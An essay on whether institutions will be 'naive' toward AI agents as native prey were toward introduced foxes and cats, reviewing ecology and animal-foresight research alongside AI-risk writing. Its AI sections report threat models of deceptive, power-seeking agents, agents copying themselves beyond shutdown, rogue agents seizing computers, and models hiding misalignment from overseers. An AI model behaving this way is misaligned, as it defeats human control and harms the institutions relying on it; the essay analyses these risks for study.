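# Human foresight and the comparison between naive prey and institutions facing novel AI

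## Prey naivety, and the claim that institutions would be naive toward AI

Prey naivety is the failure of prey to recognise a predator, or to respond effectively to it, because they lack experience with that kind of predator. Ecologists use the idea mainly to explain why so many native animals died out, especially on islands and in Australia, after people introduced cats, foxes and other predators. Governments, regulators and companies similarly have almost no experience with AI systems that act on their own, and on a pessimistic view they will at first respond about as poorly as those animals did. One reply is that the comparison fails because people, unlike these animals, can imagine, model and rehearse a threat before it arrives. The strength of the original comparison depends on what naivety in animals consists of, which is less settled than popular accounts suggest.

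Australia's small mammals are a prominent example. They had lived with dingoes for thousands of years, but none had met a red fox or a cat until the last two centuries. *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness* (Wooster, Ramp and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed. A 2015 assessment by Woinarski and colleagues blamed foxes for the extinction of 13 mammal species and the decline of another 45. Three species of potoroo, a small relative of the kangaroo, died out about ten years after foxes became established in parts of New South Wales. When conservationists released captive bettongs (marsupials of the same family) that had never lived with foxes, foxes were the main cause of death.

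Prey naivety is easier to see on islands. Charles Darwin wrote of "very silly birds" that hunters could walk up to on an island without people, and *Savviness of prey to introduced predators* (Wallach, Ramp and colleagues, 2022) treats his line as the classic description. New Zealand's kakapo, a flightless parrot, nests on the ground and gives mating calls that are easy to trace. Neither habit was harmful when the country had no hunting mammals. There were 126 kakapo left when *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World* (Carthey and Blumstein, 2018) described the bird.

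Some researchers doubt that naivety, or even predation, caused all of these losses. *Novel predators emit novel cues* reports that introduced predators have twice the impact of native ones and attributes the gap to naivety, and Stepkovich et al. (2024) still call naivety a major factor in species declines worldwide. But *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions* sharply criticises a much-cited meta-analysis by Salo and colleagues, which found introduced predators more dangerous than native ones, because the larger effect came from four reports on Australian poison-baiting programmes that had no data on the predators. The reviewers are more persuaded by the clustering of extinctions among animals of the size that foxes and cats hunt, and they know of no other explanation for it.

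### Inexperience in the species and in the individual

An animal can lack experience of a predator because its ancestors never lived with that predator, so natural selection has given it no inborn wariness. An animal can also lack experience because it has never met the predator itself, even though its species has a long history with it. Biologists call this second kind ontogenetic naivety, a term that appears in work by Steindler et al. (2018) on the greater bilby, a burrowing marsupial.

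Carthey and Blumstein distinguish four situations, depending on whether prey have ancestral experience of a predator, recent experience, both, or neither. A marmot facing its usual predators has both. When wolves returned to Yellowstone, the elk there had ancestral experience but no recent experience. Prey that have lived with an introduced predator for a few generations have recent experience but no ancestral experience. A New Zealand bird seeing a mammalian predator for the first time has neither, and Carthey and Blumstein expect it to do worst, because it has "neither learned about nor adapted to" the predator.

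Lifetime inexperience is fairly easy to overcome. The Yellowstone elk quickly recovered their old responses to wolves. In central Australia, semi-captive bettongs living alongside introduced cats became warier within 18 months, according to evidence gathered by Wallach and colleagues, and brushtail possums with no experience of predators were avoiding cat urine a year after their release. Wariness also fades without use. Northern quolls, small marsupial carnivores, reacted less to the scent of dingoes and cats after 13 years on an island without either. *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* reports that prey can lose the ability to recognise predators after just 130 years of isolation and regain it within a single generation once the old predators return. Conservationists can also create naivety by accident when they remove introduced predators, because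 the surviving prey may be poorly prepared for the next incursion. *Predator Experience Shapes Behaviour* raises this problem for restoration projects.

Prey that have never met a particular predator may still have experience with similar ones. Carthey and Blumstein describe an "archetype" hypothesis, which holds that prey can cope with a new predator if it resembles a familiar one closely enough for their existing defences to work. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* reports that bandicoots on the Australian mainland avoid domestic dogs, which are close relatives of the dingo, while island bandicoots do not.

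### Levels of naivety

In 2007 the ecologists Peter Banks and Chris Dickman proposed that prey naivety comes in degrees. At level 1 the prey does not recognise the threat. At level 2 it recognises the threat but responds unsuitably, for example by freezing when the predator hunts by scent. At level 3 it responds suitably but is still outmatched, as when it runs from a predator that is faster over distance.

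Accounts of the scheme differ on whether there is a fourth level. *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control* lists three. Wooster and colleagues credit Banks and Dickman with a fourth, over-response, in which the prey survives but loses feeding time because it hides or keeps watch more than the danger warrants.

*Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success* (Papacostas and Freestone, 2019) reports an experiment on the New Jersey coast that shows two of the levels of naivety in one food chain. The researchers put hard clams in tanks of sediment, each with a caged crab or no crab, and measured how deep the clams burrowed over a week. The clams burrowed deepest near a native blue crab. Near an Asian shore crab, a species first seen in the area only 25 to 30 years earlier, they burrowed no deeper than clams with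 no crab, which is level 1 naivety. An uncaged shore crab foraging for 24 hours ate twice as many clams at this shallow depth as at the depth clams choose near a blue crab.

When exposed to the scent of an adult blue crab, which eats it, the shore crab fed less but kept moving about, while the other crab species mostly stayed still. Papacostas and Freestone class this as recognition with an ineffective response, which is level 2. They then tethered crabs on open sediment for a day. Predators took every shore crab but only one of each of the other two species. The trial used 11 crabs in total, so the difference is only suggestive.

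### How well the hypothesis stands

Single experiments like these can be picked to support almost any view, so meta-analyses, which statistically pool the results of many studies, are better evidence. The three main ones do not completely agree.

Anton, Geraldi and colleagues (2020) pooled 40 studies from land, sea and fresh water in *Global determinants of prey naiveté to exotic predators*. Overall, marine and freshwater prey were naive toward introduced predators, but prey on land were not. Naivety was strongest where the predator had no native relative in the same genus. It also faded with time, and Anton and colleagues estimated that prey need around 200 generations to lose enough of it to defend themselves. Explanations for the difference between water and land are conjectural. Cox and Lima proposed that land and marine animals have met a wider range of predators because they have been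 through many past mixings of species. That would fit the freshwater result but does not explain the marine one.

Banks, Carthey and Bytheway (2018), in *Australian native mammals recognise and respond to alien predators*, analysed 94 responses to predator cues. The mammals consistently recognised foxes as a danger, possibly because their ancestors had experience of dingoes, which are related to foxes. They also reacted consistently to cats, but in four of the seven available studies they reacted by taking more risk. So the simplest version of the hypothesis, that native animals do not notice the new predator, fails in the country that made it famous. The evidence looks more like level 2, and Banks and colleagues call for research into whether the responses are appropriate.

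Wallach and colleagues went further. They collected 26 studies, comprising 134 experiments, on how 36 species of small mammal react to the scent of mid-sized predators, six of them introduced and 12 native. For each experiment they calculated an effect size called Hedges' g:

g = (mean response to predator scent − mean response to control scent) / pooled standard deviation

By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The pooled g was 0.6 for both introduced and native predators, each with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 0.9. Prey responses did not detectably differ with how distantly related the introduced predator was to local predators, or with how many years or generations the prey had lived with it. Larger prey were warier of both native and introduced predators. On this evidence, prey respond to how dangerous a predator is to them, not to where it came from.

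This conflicts with Anton and colleagues' figure of 200 generations. Wallach and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to which studies each team included. Anton and colleagues combined experienced and inexperienced prey from many kinds of animal, whereas Wallach and colleagues included only wild small mammals born where the predator already lived. They deliberately excluded captive, fenced and relocated animals. Their result therefore applies to prey that have had some time with the predator, and provides little evidence about prey that have had none.

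Wooster and colleagues then tested the comparison in a field experiment, in deserts where foxes were introduced (Australia) and where they are native (Israel and North America). They filled trays with two litres of sand mixed with 30 peanut fragments, placed fox droppings or the dung of a local plant-eater beside each tray, and filmed the animals that came to feed. Small mammals in all three regions became more vigilant near the fox scent, to a similar degree. The Australian animals cut their time at the tray more than the others, but they ate no fewer nuts.

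These findings are good evidence against lasting, inborn blindness to new predators, at least in small land mammals. They are weaker evidence about what happens after recognition, because every experiment in the Wallach analysis used scent, and reacting to a scent isn't the same as escaping. Carthey and Blumstein note that prey can tell a predator's cues apart from harmless ones and still suffer heavy losses to it. Levels 2 and 3 therefore remain largely unresolved. The confidence intervals are also wide enough to include a modest difference between native and introduced predators.

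### Why first contact is the stage that matters

Wallach and colleagues accept that short-term naivety to unfamiliar predators is "well supported". One of their examples is moose in North America, which reacted less to the sounds and scents of wolves and brown bears that had been gone for decades, and were easier prey at first when those predators returned. But they dispute that the vulnerability persists once prey have lived with the predator for some generations, or even a few years.

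Wallach and colleagues acknowledge a selection effect in this evidence. Researchers can study only animals whose ancestors survived the predator's arrival, so species that vanished soon after meeting the fox are missing from the experiments. The paper grants that naivety may have contributed to past extinctions but calls the question untestable, and it notes that most of the wild studies concern species that are not threatened. Wallach and colleagues also expect any new predator to raise the death rate for a time, which can wipe out a small population.

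The abstract of *Naiveté is not forever* follows the same pattern. It describes devastating short-term losses and leaves open whether longer experience lets native species overcome their naivety. Carthey and Banks (2012) argue in *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?* that a predator cannot stay new for ever, so its prey must "either become extinct or learn and adapt".

This narrows the question a good deal for a comparison with institutions. The comparison requires only that the first encounter with AI could do serious, perhaps irreversible, damage before governments have learned about it, not that they are incapable of learning. This is the part of the biology that survives the recent meta-analyses.

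### From prey to institutions

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, with limited supervision. For example, an agent told to fix a software fault might search the code, edit it, and keep revising and testing it until the tests pass. A chatbot that drafts a letter for someone to send is barely an agent. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system.

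Ecology came into this literature mainly through the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that Darwinian selection applies to any set of things that vary and compete, and that AI agents will do both. His argument concerns incentives, and he presents his scenario as speculative. In it, companies that hand more decisions to agents outdo those that hold back. People check the agents' output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the firm drops the checks to save money. Later it gives agents open-ended tasks, along with access to bank accounts, the power to hire and fire, and control of other AI systems. Agents with weaker constraints, such as "don't get caught breaking the law" in place of "don't break the law", have more options and do better. Selection then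 favours agents that deceive and seek power, though nobody set out to build them.

He and his co-authors made the biological comparison explicit in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), writing that AIs "could become like an invasive species, with the potential to out-compete humans". A similar passage in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a reason to prefer this comparison to one with predators and prey. A fox and a bettong have different places in an ecosystem, but developers design AI systems to do what people already do, which makes the systems competitors. Native species can decline under such competition without being hunted. If that is right, the warning sign would be less an attack than a steady transfer of work and authority, which is harder to recognise as a threat.

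The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a simpler version, which he calls the "second species" argument: artificial general intelligences would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that is frightening. He likes it as an intuition pump but calls it "very far from airtight logic". One weakness he names is that humans would build the new species, whereas prey do not build their predators. His earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), uses the same image (chimpanzees should be careful about building humans) with the same reservation, that humans will control much of the process of creating and empowering new agents.

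Carlsmith's essay is more useful on recognition than on power. He retells the story of Timothy Treadwell, who lived among Alaskan grizzly bears for thirteen summers until one killed him. A man who helped clear the site thought Treadwell had behaved as if the bears were people in bear costumes. Carlsmith suggests that AI reverses the costume, because developers train the systems to seem human. An AI system that gave all the familiar signs of a helpful colleague could cause a worse failure than an animal's missing an unfamiliar scent, since it would invite trust that nobody had tested.

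Hendrycks's argument is based on competition and Carlsmith's on relative power, and neither depends on prey failing to recognise a predator. The claim that institutions would be naive toward AI adds this failure of recognition. Hendrycks comes closest to that claim when he writes that people are often not inclined to think about risks from uncommon situations, and cites COVID-19 as a case where earlier planning could have saved many lives. He concludes that institutions should plan for AI catastrophes in advance, which assumes that they can.

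The terms carry over roughly as follows.

| Term | In ecology | In the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Prey | A population with no experience of the newcomer | Governments, regulators, companies and other bodies that must deal with AI agents |
| Predator | An introduced hunter, such as the red fox in Australia | AI agents built on frontier models, where they act against people's interests |
| Recognition | The animal treats a scent, sight or sound as a sign of danger | Officials or staff identify a system, or something it does, as a hazard |
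| Response | Hiding, fleeing, feeding less | Restricting, monitoring or shutting down the system; making rules for it |
| First contact | The first months and years after the hunter arrives | The period in which agents first gain real powers with little supervision |

The levels of prey naivety also apply to institutions. An institution at level 1 would treat an AI agent as ordinary software and not consider what it might do unprompted. At level 2 it would recognize a hazard but respond in the wrong way, for example by checking what a system writes when the danger lies in what it does. At level 3 it would choose the right response, such as a shutdown, but act too late or too weakly to stop a system that had already copied itself elsewhere. The counterpart of over-response in prey would be rules that stop harmless and useful systems.

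One engineer may recognise a danger that her employer never acts on, so an institution can fail to respond to a threat that some of its members have recognised. A single animal such as a clam has no close parallel to this. Under the archetype hypothesis, institutions may also not be wholly inexperienced. A bank has long practice against human hackers, and an AI agent that breaks into computers resembles a hacker much as a dog resembles a dingo. How well the old defences work would depend on how the agent differs from human hackers, for example in speed or numbers.

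Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model rogue agents as a population that can grow by seizing computers and starting more agents. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability q, each success adds κ agents on average, and the population loses a fraction μ of its members in the time an attempt takes. Agents working alone multiply only if q exceeds μ/κ, however many there are. If they collaborate, their joint chance of success rises with their number, so they die out below a certain population size and spread above it, although no single agent has become more capable. Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and claim no precise predictions from it. Still, it describes a plausible route to level 1 naivety in an institution that does test agents, because a test on a small group could miss a danger that exists only in a large one.

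The animal evidence is reassuring in that prey that survive the first encounter usually become wary, sometimes within a year or two. But this depends on the predator staying much the same while the prey learn. Foxes, for example, hunt today much as they did when they arrived. Hendrycks expects AI systems to change far faster, with many generations passing in a single human lifetime. If he is right, an institution could learn to handle one generation of agents and be naive again toward the next.

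## The argument that foresight breaks the analogy

The reply from foresight starts from the point that an institution can prepare for a new generation of AI agents before they harm it. Foresight is the capacity to represent a possible event one has not experienced and to act now because of it. If people have this capacity and bettongs do not, the two cases differ in the respect that makes prey naive. That difference would be a disanalogy, meaning one that blocks the conclusion drawn from the comparison.

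In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) argues that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to avert them, as if everyone would sleepwalk into the danger. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, forecasts of resource shortages, and the year 2000 computer bug. He argues that most or all of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not acted with determination. Because he describes a tendency, his argument is a reason to discount gloomy forecasts somewhat, but it does not show that people will deal with any particular danger.

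### The premises

Spelled out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Prey are naive toward a new predator because they lack experience with that kind of predator.
2. Without that experience they cannot get a suitable response.
3. People can represent threats they have never experienced, and can rehearse responses to them through exercises, role-play or simulation.
4. Institutions turn these representations into protective action.
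5. The action suits the threat and comes in time.

Therefore institutions will not be naive toward AI agents in the way that prey are naive toward new predators.

The claims about prey explain why animals fail, but they are not needed to conclude that institutions will prepare. Anyone who doubts even one of the claims about people and institutions cannot reach that conclusion by this argument, however much people differ from animals.

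The premise that inexperience explains the losses would be false if prey with long experience of a predator died at the same rate as prey with none. A kakapo on its ground nest, for example, might recognise a hunting mammal at once and still lose its eggs. If bodies and habits matter more than experience, foresight doesn't address the main cause of the losses.

The claim that prey need experience with a predator to respond suitably to it would fail if they could learn to do so another way. Experience with a similar predator may be enough, as it seems to be for the bandicoots that avoid dogs. Animals that learned from what happened to others would also be an exception. Each exception narrows the gap between animals and people.

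The claim about human imagination would fail if people could picture only rearranged versions of past threats and so missed what was different about a new one. Research on human foresight mostly suggests that people have the basic capacity, but a harder test would compare what planners imagined with what then happened. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom allows for gaps in foresight. He defines an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His list of such risks includes "something unforeseen", because he thinks it would be foolish to assume that people have already imagined all the significant ones.

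To test the claim that institutions act on what people foresee, we need to know what share of the accurate warnings they received led to protective measures before the harm. Famous failures and famous successes are both biased samples. Bostrom gives one counterexample, the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which observers predicted and which happened anyway. A single ignored warning does not refute the claim, since nobody thinks institutions always act on what people foresee.

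Finally, an institution could act but protect itself against the wrong thing, or finish too late. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* compares the present to the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago, when many evolutionary paths may have been open. If AI is at a similar stage, its author argues, people have the most leverage over events now. But using that leverage would require specific rules, applied fairly consistently across the world, for a technology whose next ten years even computer scientists cannot predict. The author says this would take more coherence and foresight than people have shown so far.

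### Naive or merely unprepared

Suppose the council of a town that has never flooded receives an accurate flood map, believes it, and builds no defences. If the river then rises, was the town naive?

The council recognised the danger, so the town was not naive at level 1. It was naive at another level only if inexperience was the reason it built nothing. If a neighbouring town with the same map, budget and politics had flooded thirty years earlier and built a levee, experience would have made the difference, and the unprotected town would have been naive despite its map. If the neighbour had also built nothing, because neither town could afford a levee, the town would have been unprepared but not naive.

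The distinction matters for the argument because someone defending foresight could point to the map, say that the town was not naive, and be right about level 1 without having shown that the town was any safer. It also affects the remedy. A realistic exercise or a visit to the neighbouring town might change the council's mind if the problem is inexperience, but neither will do much if the problem is money.

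Bostrom suspects that people may find it hard to take existential risks seriously enough at least partly because they have never witnessed such a disaster. He says fiction can supply "some imaginative acquaintance" with such disasters, and mentions the film *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*. But the argument from foresight holds only if imagined floods are about as effective as remembered ones at getting councils to act.

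### Three possible conclusions

The premises support conclusions of very different strength, depending on how many of them hold.

| Conclusion | What it requires | What the first serious AI incident would look like |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison with prey fails outright | All five premises | Suitable safeguards were already in place, and they held |
| Foresight removes level 1 naivety but leaves levels 2 and 3 | People can represent the threat, and the institution takes notice | Staff had named the hazard beforehand, but the safeguards were missing, unsuitable or too weak |
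| Foresight only shortens the learning that follows the first harm | People can represent the threat, and the institution survives the harm | Little was in place, but people had plans ready and put them into effect quickly |

The claim that the comparison fails outright is hard to defend, because it fails if any one of its premises is false. The claim that foresight removes only level 1 naivety is easier to defend. It fits the town with the flood map, and also an institution that correctly identifies AI agents as a hazard but then checks only what they write. The claim about faster learning is closest to the pessimists' view, because it accepts that animals and institutions both learn after the first harm and adds that institutions learn more quickly. Faster learning is much better than nothing if the first harm is small, but it doesn't help if that harm is irreversible. Both of the weaker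 claims could be true of the same institution, which might recognise a threat early, respond badly and then correct itself quickly.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate how an institution could be good at foresight and still usually end up unprotected. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
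|---|---|---|
| Staff recognise the threat | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Leaders give it priority | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Someone funds a response | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| The response suits the threat | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| The response is ready in time | 0.7 | 0.14 |

Every step is more likely than not to succeed, but the institution's chance of protecting itself is only about 0.14. With numbers like these, removing level 1 naivety would help little by itself. If staff were certain to recognise the threat, that chance would rise only to 0.15. Raising the chance that the threat is given priority from 0.6 to 0.9 would instead increase it to 0.20.

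The remaining 0.86 is not the probability of a disaster, because the threat may never arrive. The product also depends partly on how finely the author divides the steps, since multiplying many middling probabilities gives a small number. An author can also easily set the later figures too low by forgetting that they are conditional on the earlier steps. Leaders who have made something a priority usually find money for it, and a funded team can correct a poor design. Using 0.9 for funding and 0.8 for suitability gives 0.27, twice the original result.

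A single chain may also be the wrong structure. Suppose three institutions each have an independent 0.136 chance (the unrounded figure) of building adequate protection, and one success protects everybody. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.136)³, or about 0.36. Paul Christiano makes a similar point about AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He notes that hopes, like concerns, can be disjunctive, meaning any one of several routes may be enough.

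But if all three institutions have to succeed, the chance falls to about 0.0025, or one in 400. Which calculation applies depends on the threat. One good warning system might serve a whole continent, while an AI agent that can copy itself may need only one careless host. Bostrom makes the same point about self-replicating nanobots, where "even a single breach could be terminal". It is also doubtful that the institutions would succeed or fail independently, since those that read the same reports and hire the same experts will probably make the same mistakes.

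The example so far also assumes only one attempt. Let p be the chance that the first attempt works, s the chance that the institution survives a failure and can still act, and r the chance that its second attempt works. Then

P(protected by the second attempt) = p + (1 − p) × s × r

With p = 0.136, s = 0.8 and r = 0.5, the result is about 0.48. With s = 0 it stays at 0.14. A survivable first failure therefore helps this institution more than any of the foresight improvements above.

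### When the first failure may be the last

Bostrom's case for foresight concerns threats for which s is zero. People learned to cope with dangerous animals, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, because these happened many times. An existential catastrophe happens at most once and leaves no opportunity to learn from it. Bostrom concludes that waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience is unworkable. He argues that humanity needs the foresight to anticipate new kinds of threat and the willingness to take decisive preventive action and bear its moral and economic costs.

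This makes foresight necessary but does not show that institutions have enough of it. Bostrom's reasons for doubting that they do resemble the idea of prey naivety. He writes that humans have not evolved mechanisms for managing such risks, "either biologically or culturally", and that institutions which grew out of experience with other risks may not be reliable here. He expects democracies to find it difficult to act decisively before a visible demonstration of the danger, but he rules out waiting for one because the demonstration might itself be the catastrophe.

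The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that people are not on course to solve alignment in time and "on the first critical try". He does not claim that alignment is impossible in principle, or that it would be beyond human science given a century and unlimited retries.

Christiano replies that Yudkowsky conflates two claims. Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failure to study, he says, and any AI system able to develop very dangerous technology will come after systems that did something slightly less impressive. This is a good reply about the science, but it is less reassuring about institutions, as Christiano makes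 clear. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so they will not be forced to learn how to solve it in time, and he thinks this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder". In 2019 he thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to a novel, high-stakes challenge, and COVID-19 lowered his confidence.

The same dispute continues in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, an online discussion of Yudkowsky's essay. One side argues that developers never have to make a large leap, because a method that worked on one model only has to carry over to the next, slightly stronger one. A critic answers that small steps are less safe when the system may be working against its overseers, since a modest gain in ability could give it options that nobody had defended against. Another participant worries that Anthropic, an AI company, relies partly on its models being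 unable to hide misalignment, an assumption that weakens as models improve. If that is right, a long run without serious incidents would become less informative when it mattered most.

Small incidents are useful evidence about large ones to the extent that they share causes. Bostrom accepts that minor meteor impacts help scientists estimate the probability of a catastrophic one, though he says that most serious existential risks have no such precedent. An AI agent that deletes files because it misread an instruction is useful evidence about careless agents, but may be poor evidence about deceptive ones. The sociologist Steve Fuller, writing in 2015 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), considers it much more likely that a catastrophe would kill a substantial part of humanity than all of it. That would leave survivors who could learn, so s would be above zero, but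 only after an enormous loss of life.

### How much the comparison proves

All this assumes that the comparison with prey is informative. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) argues that such comparisons establish almost nothing about how real AI systems behave, give the false impression of a credible model, and are chosen for the feeling they produce. One of his examples is the researcher Ajeya Cotra's comparison of AI development to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee that could tear off your face once it grew up. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows a bad outcome is logically possible, but sees no reason to think it shows one is likely.

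A 2026 opinion piece in GeekWire compares AI entering workplaces to invasive species entering ecosystems, through routes that nobody watches and one defensible deployment at a time. Barnett also expects AI systems to be "numerous and everywhere", but he finds the prospect fairly comforting because people will have shaped, inspected and selected them, and because he expects oversight to increase dramatically. He presents this as an evocative picture, not an argument. Both writers expect AI to spread widely, and whether that sounds bad or good depends mostly on the image they choose.

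*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* sets out the logic of arguments from analogy. Here the argument would be that prey suffer heavy losses when they first meet a new predator, that institutions facing AI agents are similar enough to prey in the relevant ways, and that institutions will therefore suffer heavy losses too. The argument from foresight disputes the similarity. If it succeeds, it removes one reason to expect heavy losses, but it doesn't give a reason to expect small ones. Institutions might still be badly prepared because of cost, competition or inattention. So if the comparison is weak evidence of danger, as Barnett's objection implies, refuting it is equally weak evidence of safety.

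Barnett's objection is strongest against comparisons that claim to describe AI systems, since the biology of foxes is no guide to what an AI agent will do. But prey naivety is mainly about the defenders, and its levels are a useful guide to the ways defenders can fail. Anyone forecasting systems that do not yet exist must also reason from something that does. Still, there is more direct evidence about institutions. Governments and companies have received many warnings about dangers that were new to them, and how they responded bears on the question more than the fate of bettongs or the general human capacity for imagination.

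## What human foresight adds to animal learning

The argument from foresight assumes that people have an ability that prey lack. Psychologists mostly take this ability to be mental time travel, or reliving past events and picturing future ones. Suddendorf and Corballis (2007), in *The evolution of foresight*, treat remembering the past and imagining the future as one faculty. Some amnesic patients who cannot answer simple questions about yesterday also cannot say what might happen tomorrow, and children begin to answer both kinds of question at about age four. Memory for particular events is also unreliable, which would be odd if its main function were to keep records. Suddendorf and Corballis propose that its primary role is to provide "raw material" for imagining possible futures.

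Animals also prepare for the future, but usually less flexibly than humans do. A hibernating animal may hoard food before a winter it has never experienced, because natural selection has favoured the habit. Suddendorf and Corballis rank such mechanisms by flexibility, and their scheme applies to predators roughly as follows.

| Kind of preparation | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inborn | Natural selection over many generations | A young salmon avoids pike without ever having met one |
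| Procedural | A learned link between a signal and what follows it | A bettong hides from a scent that once came before an attack |
| Semantic | General knowledge | A farmer knows that foxes dig under fences |
| Episodic | Picturing a particular event | The farmer pictures a fox digging under this fence tonight, and buries wire along it |

Something in the surroundings has to trigger inborn and procedural responses, but a farmer can prepare for a fox when none is in sight.

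In 2017 Adam Bulley, Julie Henry and Suddendorf published a taxonomy of thinking about threats, which links mental time travel to research on anxiety. Bulley (2018), in *The role of prospective cognition in human decision-making*, summarises that work's main point that foresight lets people manage threats they anticipate, but the same processes are central to anxiety disorders. He also tested whether imagining a threat changes people's choices. In a large experiment, participants imagined future threats or pleasant future events while choosing between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. Both groups valued the later rewards more than participants who had pictured something emotionally neutral, but their willingness to take risks did not change. Imagining a threat therefore made people more patient, but this does not show that it would make them protect themselves. Ainslie (2007), in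 *Foresight has to pay off in the present moment*, had already objected to Suddendorf and Corballis that scenarios built from memories are not enough without a motive to act on them now.

### Can other animals plan?

In 2007 Suddendorf and Corballis found no convincing evidence of mental time travel in other animals. Under their demanding standard, an animal has to solve a problem it does not yet face, and researchers have to rule out chance, inborn habits and simpler kinds of learning.

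Ravens provided a well-known challenge to that verdict. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) tested five hand-raised birds, four in each of two tasks. In one task, the birds learned that a certain stone released a reward from an apparatus. The researchers then removed the apparatus and, an hour later, offered the birds a tray holding the stone and three useless objects. The researchers brought the apparatus back 15 minutes after the birds chose. In the other task, the birds learned to swap a token for food, then had to pick the token before the person who would accept it appeared.

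With the 15-minute delay, the ravens chose and used the stone in about 11 of 14 trials on average. They took 143 of 144 possible tokens and exchanged 78% of them. With a 17-hour delay, they succeeded in 89% of the stone trials and 96% of the token trials. Kabadayi and Osvath then added a piece of food that the birds could eat at once but that was less attractive than the later reward. The ravens still chose the stone or the token about 73% of the time, and they did so every time when the later reward was closer in time and space.

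Suddendorf argues in Scientific American's *2 Mental Abilities Separate Humans from Animals* that the ravens had merely learned to like the stone, because it was the only object that training had paired with rewards. Kabadayi and Osvath stress that every bird chose correctly on its first trial in each task, but a bird with a trained preference would have done so too. The rise to 100% is harder for the critics to explain, since a fixed liking for an object shouldn't depend on how soon it will be useful. But the birds had just walked past the apparatus or the experimenter, and the sight of either could have prompted them.

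Studies of apes face the same problem. *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013) found that chimpanzees and orangutans could save an object and trade it for food after a long delay, but it also acknowledges that after so much training the apes may have picked the object only because it had earned them food. In *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), Lind thinks researchers underrate this kind of learning, and he simulates the raven study and an earlier ape study with a model that uses only conditioning.

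Corballis has since moved away from the position he took with Suddendorf. In *Language, Memory, and Mental Time Travel*, he traces mental time travel far back in evolution, citing evidence from great apes, voles, rats, ravens, scrub jays and cuttlefish. In *Wandering tales* (2013), he also points to activity in the rat hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, that seems to replay routes through a maze or run through them in advance. In *A short natural history of mental time travels*, Osvath and Johansson (2024) similarly see a continuous evolutionary process, and object to treating human psychology as the standard. In *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down*, Scarf, Smith and Stuart (2014) held apes to the same criteria as preschool children and found mental time travel "present but not ubiquitous" in apes.

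### The forked tube

Redshaw and Suddendorf designed a simpler test in 2016 that needs no training with tools. They dropped a reward down a vertical tube, and apes and children aged two to four readily put a hand under the exit to catch it. Then they switched to a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, where the reward could fall from either exit and only covering both guaranteed a catch. Four-year-olds covered both exits immediately and kept doing so. Apes and two-year-olds tended to cover one and caught the reward about half the time. Asian elephants have since performed much like two-year-old children, according to *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*.

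Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024), in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, count 14 apes and monkeys across their experiments. Three chimpanzees, one orangutan and one capuchin monkey covered both exits without having seen anyone do it, but all five went back to covering one. An animal that understood why covering both worked would presumably have kept doing it. According to *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare for certain and uncertain future*, the apes went on doing poorly even when the experimenter made the food fall from whichever exit they had left open, which gave them a good reason to learn.

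The main objection is that the task demands more than foresight. Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *Invited Reply*, point out that an ape must see that the reward could come out on either side and must also invent an unfamiliar action. In a separate study by Lambert and Osvath, chimpanzees covered both exits on 24.4% of trials when two rewards fell at once, but on only 3.4% when a single reward could fall from either exit. Even with two rewards they usually failed to cover both exits, which shows that the movement is not easy for them. Redshaw and Suddendorf conclude from the gap between the two rates that the difficulty was at least partly mental.

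Engelmann and colleagues had made the action easier by first teaching chimpanzees to steady two tilting platforms that held food. When a falling stone could knock the food off either platform, the chimpanzees held both on 72% of trials. But they also held both on 49% of trials when only one was at risk. Redshaw and Suddendorf suggest that the extra tube exit in the first case merely drew attention to the second platform. Engelmann and colleagues accept that this is possible, but reply that an earlier experiment of theirs without this flaw also favoured the chimpanzees. They also report a failure on a task with hidden rewards, and propose that researchers on both sides design the next experiments together.

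Children can imagine a danger without preparing for it. *Future thinking* (Seed and Dickerson, 2016) describes an experiment in which a toy mouse could go down either branch of a forked slide and children could lay out mats to catch it. Only a minority of the three- to five-year-olds put down two mats, even though the children could say where the mouse would have ended up if it had gone the other way.

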